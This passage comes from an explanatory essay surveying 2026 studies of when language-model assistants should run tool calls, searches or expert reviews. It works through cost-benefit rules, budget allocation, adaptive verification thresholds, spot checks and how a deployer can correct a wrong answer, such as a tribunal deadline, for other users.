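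The models used tools almost as often on easy problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but it often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Gemini also often made no calls on problems it solved that rarely. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly treated those problems as solved. If so, a deployer that lets the model decide when to check loses checks on confident errors, where they are most needed.

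### Telling a model to check only when needed

The natural remedy is to instruct the assistant on when to check. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such instructions on 2,250 tasks that involved calculation, factual knowledge or following a long procedure. The tasks had three levels of difficulty. An easy one might ask for the capital of France, and a hard one might ask about an invented entity that no model could have read about.

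Without any guidance, the six open models used tools far too much. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" cut an average of just 6 calls per 100 tasks.

Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly had a larger effect, but the models also dropped calls they needed. For every 100 calls they skipped, they lost about 11 right answers on easy tasks and about 32 on hard ones. A deployer that uses such a prompt to save money therefore loses the most accuracy on hard tasks, where the tool matters.

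Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool made some of them more selective about calling tools on easy tasks, but performance on hard tasks still suffered. It also badly hurt the Llama models' performance. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83% to 48% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

The same instruction can also affect two products very differently. In the study of news questions, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small were both told to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. Grok searched on 90% of the questions and Mistral on 20%.

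Training may explain part of the overuse. Developers often reward a model for reaching the right final answer, regardless of how many tool calls it made. Zeng and colleagues found that tool calls rose by up to 65% during such training. When they added a reward for efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. A deployer that rents a finished model usually can't change its training in this way.

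### Reading the model's internal state

Sun and colleagues then looked for better information inside the models. As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. They used these results to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from the hidden states before the model started writing.

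The probes correctly ranked pairs of tasks, one that needed a tool and one that didn't, 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was still 83% to 91% among tasks of medium difficulty, so the probes weren't merely separating easy tasks from hard ones.

To use this information, Sun and colleagues started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" and let the model continue. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. On hard tasks, the model now lost about 3 right answers for every 100 calls it saved, instead of 32.

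The paper's title claims somewhat more than this. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled failures can find a pattern that the model itself cannot use. Some of the hard tasks also involved invented names, which may leave a clearer trace than a real rule the model has learned wrongly. Neither this study nor the one by Wu and colleagues shows how well a probe catches errors like Ben's.

Wu and colleagues trained a similar estimator of need. It reduced one version of Qwen3's searches from 95% of the entity questions to 68%, and the model's score hardly changed. But when Mistral Small used the estimator on a set of arithmetic problems, its calculator use rose from 5% of the problems to 43%, and its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. The model may have needed help with those problems, but it couldn't use the calculator well. An estimator of utility might have prevented this, but the ones Wu and colleagues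 trained were unreliable.

Both teams could do this only with open models, whose hidden states anyone can read. Most deployers that use GPT or Claude through an online service see only the text the model produces.

### Giving the model the odds and the price

Calibrate-Then-Act needs no access to hidden states. Ding and colleagues tested it on questions that a model could answer from memory or after one search. It works in four steps:

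1. The model states how confident it is that it can answer without searching.
2. A correction fitted to past questions turns this into a realistic probability.
3. The prompt gives the model this probability, its likely accuracy after a search, and the cost of searching.
4. The model reasons about these figures, then searches or answers.

In these tests, a search reduced the reward for a right answer from 1 to γ, a number between 0.1 and 0.65. Searching is the better choice when

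γ × (accuracy after searching) ≥ (accuracy from memory)

If the model is right 60% of the time after a search and γ is 0.5, it should search whenever its chance of being right from memory is below 30%.

Ding and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can give up some reward to look inside a box before choosing. In a third task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format and could test its guesses about the format before running its code. All results below are for Qwen3-8B, and the figures are average rewards.

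| Task | Without the estimates | With the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Box puzzle | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Factual questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| File reading | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| File reading, after training on the task | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The best possible policy earns 0.649 on the box puzzle, so the probabilities given to the model closed most of the gap. On the other tasks, they raised the reward by only 3% to 5%. The puzzle's probabilities were exact, while those for the other tasks were estimates, and the accuracy of these figures limits how well a model can decide.

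On the factual questions, the gain came from searching more when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high. The share of questions searched rose slightly overall, from 61% to 65%. In the file task, even the model trained to maximise its reward always tested something before running any code, whatever the penalties were. With the estimates, it sometimes ran the code first when it could learn that way at a lower penalty.

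The method also depends on the model reasoning before it decides. On the box puzzle, the model followed the best policy in 94% of cases when it could reason first and in 20% when it couldn't. Ding and colleagues tested only one small model, so we don't know how large the gain would be for a leading model.

### Paying for help that cannot pay off

Ding and colleagues had to estimate the best decision on most of their tasks. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the best decision is certain. Seven open models could either answer each multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned none. In the harshest condition, consulting the expert deducted at least 1.5 points. A model that did so scored at most −0.5, even if the expert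 was right, while a wrong answer of its own would have scored 0.

The models still asked for help 21% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, but the quality of the help hardly affected their requests. When the expert was free, raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise. Introducing a small charge even led four of the models to ask more often, by 12 to 14 points.

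Comparing numbers caused little difficulty, since all seven models picked the larger of two at least 98% of the time. They read the prompt less reliably, and the weakest model correctly identified its own stated chance of being right only 54% of the time. When the models had to work out from the accuracies and the cost which action would score more, they chose correctly only 59% to 69% of the time, while always giving the same answer would be correct 50% of the time. When You and colleagues supplied the two expected scores, the models chose correctly at least 83% of the time.

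But in one test, adding a table of those scores to the prompt while three models answered real questions lowered the accuracy of their answers by 6 to 36 percentage points. A deployer that adds stakes and prices to the prompt should therefore check that the answers haven't got worse.

The seven models were small, and You and colleagues turned off their reasoning, which may explain why they did so much worse than Qwen3-8B did on the box puzzle. The fault is common but far from universal. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, 28 clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions in the harshest condition, and 16 of them did so on more than half.

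### Choosing when to test a partner

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) used newer models and a task closer to checking an answer. In 74 of its scenarios, the model relies on two imperfect partners and can pay to test one of them before the work begins. The prompt states every probability and price, so the best decision can be calculated. Testing was worth its cost in 42 scenarios and not in the other 32.

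Six of the seven models regularly paid for tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague, but the result would reduce later losses by only 0.046. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test.

The models ran 108 unnecessary tests. In 61 of these, the result couldn't have improved any later decision, so the test would have been pointless even if it had used no resources. Howard's principle rules out such tests.

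Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. A model could be too careful in one situation and not careful enough in another. In a separate group of scenarios, a model could learn about its partners either by paying for an audit or by dividing the work so that each partner's result was visible. Sonnet bought the worthwhile audit in all seven matched cases but never took the opportunity to learn from the work itself. The number of tests a model runs is therefore a poor measure of how well it chooses them.

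Chu and Huang also gave the models exact probabilities for how reliable each partner was, in 24 other scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. As in the tests by You and colleagues, the models still made mistakes when they had the right figures.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at every stage in 314 of 324 scenarios, so a strong model can do this kind of reasoning when given the numbers. A deployed assistant has a harder task because it isn't told how likely it is to be wrong about a tribunal date.

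### Leaving the arithmetic to code

These studies suggest that models can check too much or too little, and that sometimes the same model does both. An instruction to check more would make Sonnet run even more useless tests, and an instruction to check less would make the models that Sun and colleagues tested skip calls on hard tasks. Telling a model to "check when needed" relies on judgement that most of these models lack.

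The deployer can instead apply the rule for a single check in a few lines of code. You et al. tested a version of this with eight models that answered 2,000 trivia questions. For each question, the rule chose between the model's answer and a larger model's answer by comparing their expected scores. It scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models did when they made the choice themselves. The answers were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from choosing better between them.

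On trivia questions with equal stakes, a rule that used only each model's overall accuracy did just as well as one that used its confidence on each question. This helps deployers, because measuring one error rate for answers about tribunal deadlines is much easier than obtaining a reliable probability for every answer. The result may not hold when a category mixes easy and hard questions, and the models tested were again small.

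The code also needs the stakes and the price of a check, because confidence alone doesn't show which answers are most worth checking. Suppose a deployer checks every answer with less than 80% confidence. It would check a film's release year given at 70% confidence, where a mistake costs 20 cents and a five-cent check saves slightly less than five cents on average, but skip a tribunal date given at 95%, where the same check saves about $24.

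Differences in price cause a similar problem. A search worth 60 cents that costs 70 isn't worth running, but one worth 40 cents that costs 5 is, and no cut-off based on value alone can reject the first and accept the second. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that choose among tools. They use a separate program to decide which tools to provide before the agent starts. In a live test on retail tasks, the agent received 4.4 information tools on average instead of 7, with about the same success.

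If the estimate behind a rule in code is wrong, the rule will still apply it every time. The model can still help by flagging a missing date or a page that doesn't settle the question. A deployer with a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol might let it make more of the decisions, but should first count both the checks that couldn't have changed an answer and the errors that went out unchecked. Counting searches alone isn't enough, because GPT-5.5's searches on the entity questions would have looked sensible by that measure.

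## Dividing a checking budget across many answers

An assistant that answers thousands of questions a day may have more worthwhile checks to make than its deployer can pay for. The deployer then has to choose among them, and the best guide is how much loss each check averts for every dollar it costs:

L × [p×d − (1−p)×e] / c

The deployer ranks the answers by this figure and checks down the list. It stops when the budget runs out, or earlier if another dollar of checking would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

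The ranking should account for cost because a cheap check leaves money for others. A $20 lawyer's review that prevents $300 of loss saves $15 per dollar spent. A five-cent search that prevents $5 of loss saves $100 per dollar. The deployer could run 400 such searches for $20 and prevent $2,000 of loss.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers nearly the same way. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how serious the error is, then divide by the cost of the review. They point out that working down the ranked list is a shortcut, because finding the best set of checks is a knapsack problem, like choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. The shortcut can fail when one check uses most of the budget. If a deployer has $20 left and spends five cents on a search first, it can no longer afford the lawyer.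 When every check costs a few cents, the shortcut loses at most about the value of one check.

Their experiment shows why the ranking should include the detection rate, d, as well as the chance of an error. They built 720 answers from public collections of financial and scientific questions, planted errors in half of them, and simulated a reviewer with time to check only some. The reviewer could correct a wrong figure from the source table, but an overstated claim often had no single right correction. The table shows the share of wrong answers left uncorrected.

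| Share of answers reviewed | Chosen at random | Likeliest errors first | Ranking by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 82.3% | 70.4% | 55.6% |

With the two smallest budgets, starting with the most likely errors did slightly worse than choosing at random, because the reviewer couldn't fix most of the errors it found. The test favours the researchers' ranking, since they planted the errors and set by hand how fixable each kind was. Making every kind look somewhat more fixable removed the ranking's advantage. The ranking also left more harm in place when the researchers weighted errors by severity, because the most severe kinds were hard to fix.

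### A day of 10,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a day. Most are about things like films and recipes, some about purchases, and a few about matters like tribunal deadlines. A check costs $0.05, corrects 80% of wrong answers and never makes a right one wrong. Users challenge 10% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, the latter being the rate in the experiment with planted mistakes.

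| Stakes | Answers | Error probability | Loss per error | Total loss if unchecked | Loss averted per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 5% | $1 | $400 | $0.04 |
| Medium | 1,800 | 10% | $20 | $3,600 | $1.60 |
| High | 200 | 10% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $80 |

Without any checks, wrong answers cost $24,000, and the 200 high-stakes answers account for $20,000 of that.

| Policy | Checks | Cost | Loss averted |
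|---|---|---|---|
| Check challenged answers | 1,168 | $58 | $7,296 |
| Check the same number, highest stakes first | 1,168 | $58 | $17,549 |
| Check all medium and high stakes, plus challenged low stakes | 2,912 | $146 | $19,002 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | $500 | $19,200 |

Challenge-triggered checking does badly here because 912 of its 1,168 checks go to low-stakes answers, where they prevent $122 in losses. Users also leave 62% of the high-stakes errors unchallenged, which costs $12,400. For the same money, ranking by stakes covers all 200 high-stakes answers and 968 of the medium-stakes ones, and prevents 2.4 times as much loss.

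A routine check on a low-stakes answer costs 5 cents and averts 4 cents of losses, so the deployer should check these answers only when a user challenges them. A challenge raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 17%, and a check then averts about 13 cents. The policy in the third row therefore combines the two approaches. Checking the remaining 7,088 low-stakes answers as well would cost another $354 and avert only $198.

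Combining them also helps when the deployer can run only 1,168 checks. It could check the 200 high-stakes answers and 846 of the medium-stakes ones before sending them, and save the remaining 122 checks for when users challenge the other medium-stakes answers. This averts about $17,933, about $385 more than ranking by stakes alone.

A deployer that judges policies by their hit rate, the share of checks that fall on a wrong answer, would choose the wrong one here. The hit rate is about 19.5% for checks on challenged answers and 10% for checks ranked by stakes. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) uses the hit rate but warns that a policy can also score well on it by checking very little. The loss averted is a better measure because it counts both the errors a policy misses and how much harm they do.

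### Saving money for later questions

The deployer rarely sees the whole day's answers before choosing which to check. If it checks every medium- and high-stakes answer in order of arrival, and they arrive evenly, its 1,168 checks run out 58% of the way through the day. It then averts about $11,000 instead of $17,549, because it has none left for the high-stakes questions that arrive later.

Airlines have a similar problem when they sell a cheap seat that a later passenger might buy at full fare. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) takes from that field the idea of a bid price, which is what a unit of capacity would be worth if the seller kept it for later. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), on when a small model should hand a question to a larger one, gives a rule that works equally well for checks. The deployer goes ahead if

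(expected loss averted) − k × c > 0

and sets k so that total spending matches the budget. In the example, k is 32, because the last checks that the deployer can afford are on medium-stakes answers and avert $32 per dollar. If spending runs ahead of plan, the deployer raises k, and if money is piling up, it lowers k.

Economists call k a shadow price. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to dividing a fixed number of tokens among a batch of queries, some of which are better abandoned. The shadow price also shows whether the budget is the right size. When k is 32, another dollar of checking would prevent $32 of loss, so the budget is too small. At $100 a day, the deployer could check every medium- and high-stakes answer, and further routine checks would not be worth their cost. But users bear most of the losses while the deployer pays for the checks, so the deployer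 may have little reason to raise the budget.

The deployer should use code for this ranking too. When Wu and colleagues limited the number of searches, the order in which models chose to use them matched the true benefits only weakly, and the match got much worse as the limit rose.

### When challenges are the better guide

Ranking by stakes works in the example because the stakes differ a thousandfold and the deployer can see the difference. If every answer instead had the same stakes and a 6% chance of being wrong, all 10,000 answers would tie, and 1,168 checks chosen at random would correct about 56 errors. The same number of checks on challenged answers would correct about 182, because a challenged answer is more than three times as likely to be wrong as an average one. A deployer whose assistant only recommends films should therefore check answers when users challenge them.

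User challenges also help when the deployer misjudges the stakes. Suppose it mistakes half of the high-stakes answers for low-stakes ones, perhaps because those users asked for a draft letter and never mentioned a deadline. Its 1,168 ranked checks now avert about $9,709. If it also checks whichever of the 100 misjudged answers users challenge, it averts another $3,040.

The deployer doesn't know which 100 those are, so it has to check challenges to everything it has labelled low-stakes, about 925 answers. Each of these checks averts an average of about $3.42, more than twice as much as a check on a medium-stakes answer. Even with no extra money, the deployer should therefore move 925 checks from medium-stakes answers to these challenges, which raises the total averted from $9,709 to about $11,391. In this example, the move is worthwhile if the deployer has misjudged more than about 44 of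 the 200 high-stakes answers. If it has misjudged fewer, it should check the medium-stakes answers before challenges to low-stakes ones.

### Separate limits for money and delay

The ranking converts waiting time into dollars and adds it to the fee. That works for choosing between two checks on one answer, but a single daily total can hide delays at particular hours, because the deployer can move money from one hour to another but can't do that with time. Five dollars saved in the morning will pay for 100 checks in the evening, but users may still have to wait for them even if the search service was idle that morning.

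Suppose a change in the law makes the news and 300 people ask about it at once. The checks cost $15, which the deployer can easily afford. But if its search service can run only 20 checks at a time and each takes five seconds, the last person waits 75 seconds. Some users will have left before they get the answer.

The deployer can set a daily limit on spending and a separate limit on how long any user waits. If a check would exceed the waiting limit, the assistant can send a draft marked as unconfirmed and finish the check afterwards, if it can still reach the user. When many checks are waiting, the highest-stakes ones should go first. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) similarly sets separate limits on tool calls and tokens for agents that search and reason, so an agent can run out of one while it still has plenty of the other.

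### A cheap test before an expensive check

When a good check takes a lot of time or money, the deployer can run a quick test on every answer and use the result to decide which answers need the good check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls these weak and strong verification. The weak test gives each answer a score, w, for how likely it is to be right. The score might come from a second look, such as asking the model again and seeing how often its answers agree, or from a quick search. The strong check, such as an expert's review, settles whether the answer is right.

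The deployer can accept an answer, reject it, or escalate it to the strong check. Suppose a lawyer's review costs $20, accepting a wrong answer costs $800, and rejecting a right one costs $100 because the user has to look for help elsewhere. If w is an accurate probability, the expected costs are:

- Accept: (1 − w) × $800
- Reject: w × $100
- Escalate: $20

It is best to accept an answer when w is above 0.975, reject it when w is below 0.2, and escalate it in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with accurate scores, the best policy always has two thresholds like these. The scores also have to separate good answers from bad ones, and scores that are accurate only on average may not do that.

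Scores are rarely accurate in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. The deployer chooses α, the share of wrong answers it is willing to accept, and β, the share of right answers it is willing to reject. Whenever a strong check shows that an answer was wrong, the algorithm moves the accept threshold, τ:

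new τ = τ + η × (A − α) / q

Here A is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't, η is the step size, and q is the probability that the algorithm runs the strong check on that answer. q is 1 for answers between the thresholds and small for the rest, because the algorithm runs strong checks on only a random few of those.

With α at 0.15, η at 0.01 and q at 0.1, a wrong answer found above the accept threshold raises that threshold by 0.085, and one found between the two thresholds lowers it by 0.0015. The increase is divided by q because only one in ten answers above the threshold is checked, so each wrong answer found there counts ten times. The increases and decreases balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the accept threshold. The reject threshold moves in the same way when a strong check shows that an answer was right, with β as the target.

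Kiyani and colleagues prove that this limits how far each error rate can exceed its target, whatever users ask and however poor the scores are. The limit holds with any confidence the deployer chooses, and it shrinks as answers accumulate. At 95% confidence, with η at 0.05 and q at 0.1, it is 47 percentage points after 600 wrong answers (one day's worth in the earlier example) and about 4 points after 60,000.

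The guarantee is also an average over all answers, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters more when the stakes vary. With α at 5%, the algorithm could accept 30 of the day's 600 wrong answers. Those 30 could include all 20 high-stakes errors, which cause $20,000 of the $24,000 loss. The deployer could run the algorithm separately for each level of stakes, but with only 20 high-stakes errors a day, it would take months to reach a useful guarantee for them. Checking all 200 high-stakes answers is simpler.

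In one test, a model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. It solved 33.6% of them with a weak check alone, and 44.2% when a strong check examined every step, which took an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With Selective Strong Verification, it solved 43.1% using 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. The first strong checks were the most useful, as an average of 1.24 per puzzle raised the success rate to 39.0%.

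The algorithm saved less checking on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when every candidate answer got a strong check. In tests of six models on questions about company finances, *BudgetVerify* (2026) also reports large initial gains followed by diminishing returns.

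### Choosing among several cheap tests

A weak test that works well on easy questions may be too confident on hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extended the method to a group of weak tests. For each answer, their algorithm, OMVV, picks one test at random, with higher odds for tests that have a lower price and whose scores have more closely matched the strong check. Each test has its own pair of thresholds.

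They prove that both error rates stay near their targets here too, within a margin that shrinks as each test handles more answers. They also prove that the algorithm's average performance approaches that of the best single test, even though nobody knows in advance which test is best.

In the experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote five candidate answers to each problem, and two small Qwen models served as the weak tests. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average verification cost per candidate, with a strong check counted as 1.

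| Problems | Cheaper test only | Dearer test only | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67.8%, cost 0.37 | 69.8%, cost 0.34 | 73.3%, cost 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0%, cost 0.37 | 72.5%, cost 0.40 | 85.5%, cost 0.37 |
| Trivia | 80.3%, cost 0.29 | 80.5%, cost 0.34 | 83.3%, cost 0.28 |
| Algebra | 92.7%, cost 0.27 | 93.8%, cost 0.37 | 96.7%, cost 0.26 |

OMVV did best on all four, and it used the test that needs more resources more often on harder problems. On the mathematics problems, it used the less intensive test 55% of the time for easy ones and 19% for hard ones. But switching between tests may not explain the whole gain, because OMVV also factored in how many other candidate answers agreed with the one it was judging, and adjusted each test's scores using past results.

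The single-test versions followed the original procedure of Kiyani and colleagues and aimed to accept at most 20% of wrong answers, but they accepted between 26% and 84%. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, because each run covered only a few hundred problems and the margin was still wide. However, a deployer shouldn't assume that it has reached its target in the first few days.

### Random checks among accepted answers

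Both algorithms run the strong check on a few of the answers they would otherwise accept. Without these spot checks, the deployer would have no information about errors above the threshold, so nothing would raise a threshold that was too low, and the algorithm would go on accepting wrong answers.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a system without such checks. A small model answers first, a larger model takes over if the small one isn't confident, and a person takes over if the models are too uncertain. The system adjusts its thresholds using the correct answers it gets when a person steps in. Because people step in only on questions that seemed uncertain, the system gets no feedback on answers that a model got wrong with confidence.

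Confidently wrong answers are hard to pick out for review. In tests on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used signals in the models' output to choose which 20% of answers a person should review. This caught only 7% to 25% of the confidently wrong answers, while a random choice would catch about 20%. Probes that read the models' internal states caught 26% to 40%, but most deployers can't see those states.

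The number of spot checks needed depends on what the deployer wants to learn. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing whether an organisation's staff still understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when 25% of cases fail. For the same chance of finding a wrong answer, a deployer whose checks are always right needs 90 checks if 5% of answers are wrong, and 459 if 1% are. Measuring the error rate takes more checks. If 400 such checks find 20 errors, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. If the checks miss a fifth of errors, dividing the measured rate by 0.8 corrects for the misses.

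The proposal also recommends choosing some audits at random within each part of the organisation. A deployer can likewise draw a separate sample for each level of stakes. In the example, the deployer would learn little from sampling high-stakes answers, because it should check them all even if only one in 10,000 is wrong. Sampling is more useful for low-stakes answers, because an estimated 5% are wrong and routine checks become worthwhile above 6.25%. The deployer can spot-check 400 of them for $20, and can do so overnight, when nobody is waiting.

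A spot check can also reveal that the deployer misjudged the stakes. If 100 of the 8,100 answers labelled low-stakes are really high-stakes, a sample of 300 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. To recognise it, the reviewer has to check what the user was trying to do as well as whether the answer was right.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds spot checks into a simpler method. An auditor reviews every answer that scores below a single threshold, along with a random share, γ, of the rest. The threshold moves after each error the auditor finds. On average, the share of errors that escape review is within (1/η + 1/γ) / n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.05 and γ at 0.1, that is 5 percentage points when n is 600. This bound is much tighter than the 47 points from Kiyani and colleagues,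 but it applies to the average over many possible runs, so any single run could do worse.

Gibbs and colleagues argue that the earlier algorithm calls for more strong checks than necessary, and offer a more efficient one. They also show that no algorithm can learn quickly here, because only strong checks reveal errors. A deployer needs about eight times as many answers to halve the remaining shortfall.

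The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With 20 errors, the margin is 150 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The deployer can instead limit escaped errors as a share of all answers, which gives a margin of 0.3 percentage points after 10,000 answers. But this standard is easier to meet, since an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time stays within a 1% limit without any checks. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor never makes a mistake and that every audit uses the same amount of the budget, and neither is true of web searches.

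When a spot check finds an error, the deployer should correct it, because the check has already been run and the user may still have time to act on the right answer. OMVV, however, uses the result only to adjust its settings and leaves the accepted answer as it was.

### When a user challenges a checked answer

Suppose the assistant looks up Anna's deadline and tells her it is 13 March, and she still asks whether it is sure. The assistant should first show her the passage it relied on and how it counted the days. This takes almost no extra work, because it already has the page, and it gives her something specific to agree or disagree with.

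If Anna still objects, another check may be worthwhile, but only if it could find something the first one missed. Suppose 6% of drafts are wrong and a check corrects 80% of them without spoiling any right answers. After the check, 1.2% of answers are wrong. If Anna's challenge is as informative as the ones in the earlier examples, it raises the chance that her answer is wrong to about 4.4%. A five-cent check that finds 80% of the remaining errors is then worth its cost when the stakes are above about $1.40. If the assistant repeats its first search and finds only 10% of them, the stakes have to be above about $11.

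Either check passes that test for a tribunal deadline. The main risk of repeating the search is that the assistant will treat a second confirmation as new evidence. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) similarly warns that when repeated attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, each failure carries less information than it would if the attempts were independent.

The second check should therefore use a different source, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the assistant can refer Anna to an adviser. The best second source is the one that corrects the most mistakes made by the first, which may not be the most accurate source overall.

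In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) had four language models review one another's answers to 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They chose reviewers either by their accuracy when answering alone or by the results of their reviews on a sample of questions with known answers. Choosing by review results made the final answers 2.94 percentage points more accurate on new questions, but made no difference on a separate set of numerical reports. A deployer could run the same comparison on answers that passed its first check.

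If two different sources agree, the assistant should stop checking and explain what Anna has probably misunderstood, for example that the three months run from the dismissal, not from the certificate. It should check again if she offers something new, such as a letter from the tribunal or a different dismissal date. Without this limit, one persistent user could use up checks that would do more good on other answers.

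### Correcting the answer for other users

When Anna's challenge exposes a mistake, Ben may be about to act on the same mistake. The deployer can find out only if it keeps a record of the rule and source behind each answer. It also has to work out what caused the error. If the assistant miscounted the days for Anna, the error probably affects only her, but if it used the wrong rule, everyone who asked about that kind of deadline may have a wrong date.

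Suppose 300 people received answers based on the same rule, and the deployer now thinks that 60% of those answers are wrong. Rechecking all 300 would cost $15, and a quarter of the corrections would arrive before the user acts. With stakes of $1,000 per answer and a detection rate of 80%, each recheck averts an average loss of $120, compared with $80 for a first check on a high-stakes answer. These 300 rechecks should therefore come first, even though most of the corrections will arrive too late.

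The assistant should recheck each answer against that user's own dates, because some answers may still be right. The deployer should confirm the rule with a better source before it contacts anyone, since a false correction would reach 300 people. It should then contact the users with the closest deadlines first.

Each message should give the old date, the new one and the source, and tell the user what to do if the deadline has passed. A message about a dismissal claim could cause trouble if an employer or relative reads it, so the notification itself might say only that the assistant has corrected an earlier answer. The deployer needs permission to keep the records and contact people. The assistant could ask for it when giving the original answer: "Shall I let you know if this date turns out to be wrong?" If it had asked Ben before he closed the chat, the correction prompted by Anna's question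 could have saved his claim too.
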